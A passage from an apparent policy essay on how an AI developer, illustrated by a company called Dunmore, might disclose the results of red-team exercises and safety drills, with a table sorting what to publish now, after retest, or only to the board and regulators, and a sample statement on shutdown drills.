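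The report of an exercise lists weaknesses, which makes it valuable to a spy. The faults exist without the report, but a written list saves the spy weeks of work. Brown and Cox show that an attacker who knows the defender's own risk assessment can use it to pick a target. Dunmore can keep the routes into its systems in a separate document, stored offline with few copies. The best protection is to repair faults quickly, because a list of repaired faults is much less useful to a spy. A company should therefore avoid collecting far more faults than it can repair, such as a hundred when it can fix ten a quarter.

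Lawyers may object that someone suing the company could obtain the report, and that risk gives staff a reason to write vaguely. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established practices. The protection would have to be narrow, or companies could use an exercise to avoid blame for a danger they already knew about.

Exercises may reassure people without good reason, and this is the hardest objection to answer. CSET warns that people often treat red teaming as a guarantee of safety when it only indicates how a system might fail. A board that has seen three passes may approve a faster launch or a smaller on-call team, and the company could then be less safe than if it had never held a drill. Boards without exercises can be complacent too, because they tend to be reassured by the written plan, which is even weaker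 evidence. Dunmore could print the upper limit on the failure rate beside every result and forbid anyone to remove a protection because of a pass. Both seem worth doing, but there is little evidence on whether such warnings change boards' decisions.

### What could a developer publish?

How much a developer can safely publish depends on the procedure being tested. A thief gains a lot from knowing how testers got past the help desk, but almost nothing from knowing how many planted errors the safety reviewers missed.

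| Procedure | Publish soon after the exercise | Publish once the repair passes a retest | Show only to the board and a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Date, who ran the test, number of overdue repairs | Nothing more | Routes tried, and which ones worked |
| Evaluation sign-off | Number of planted faults, and how many the reviewers found | Examples of the faults they missed | Details of dangerous abilities |
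| Incident escalation | Number of drills, and how often staff met the time limit | How long each step took, and why | Gaps in monitoring |
| Whistleblowing channel | Time to the first reply, and whether a test report reached the right person | Faults in the channel | Anything that could identify a real reporter |

If a fault puts employees at risk, the company should tell them at once. For example, if a web form sends complaints to the person accused, staff need to know, even if the repair will take a month.

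Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division for audits, with full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and redacted versions for the public. Publication may also improve security. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack is least likely when the attacker can learn the most, because the attacker then finds that some attacks are not worth trying. A developer with strong defences might therefore benefit from publishing credible evidence of them, though this reasoning does not apply to a developer with weak ones.

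An outsider should choose the scenarios and report how difficult they were, so a company can't improve its published scores by picking easier tests. Illinois also forbids large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks, which might deter a company from boasting about a drill its staff knew about beforehand.

Dunmore's published statement could be short:

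> In October an outside evaluator ran six unannounced drills of our shutdown procedure, all on weekdays. In five of them, staff stopped the run in time. We have repaired two of the three faults found, and the third repair is 12 days overdue. These results expire in April, or sooner if we reorganize the on-call teams.

To be complete, the statement should add that one failure in six drills is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 58%, though Dunmore's press office would probably want to leave that out.
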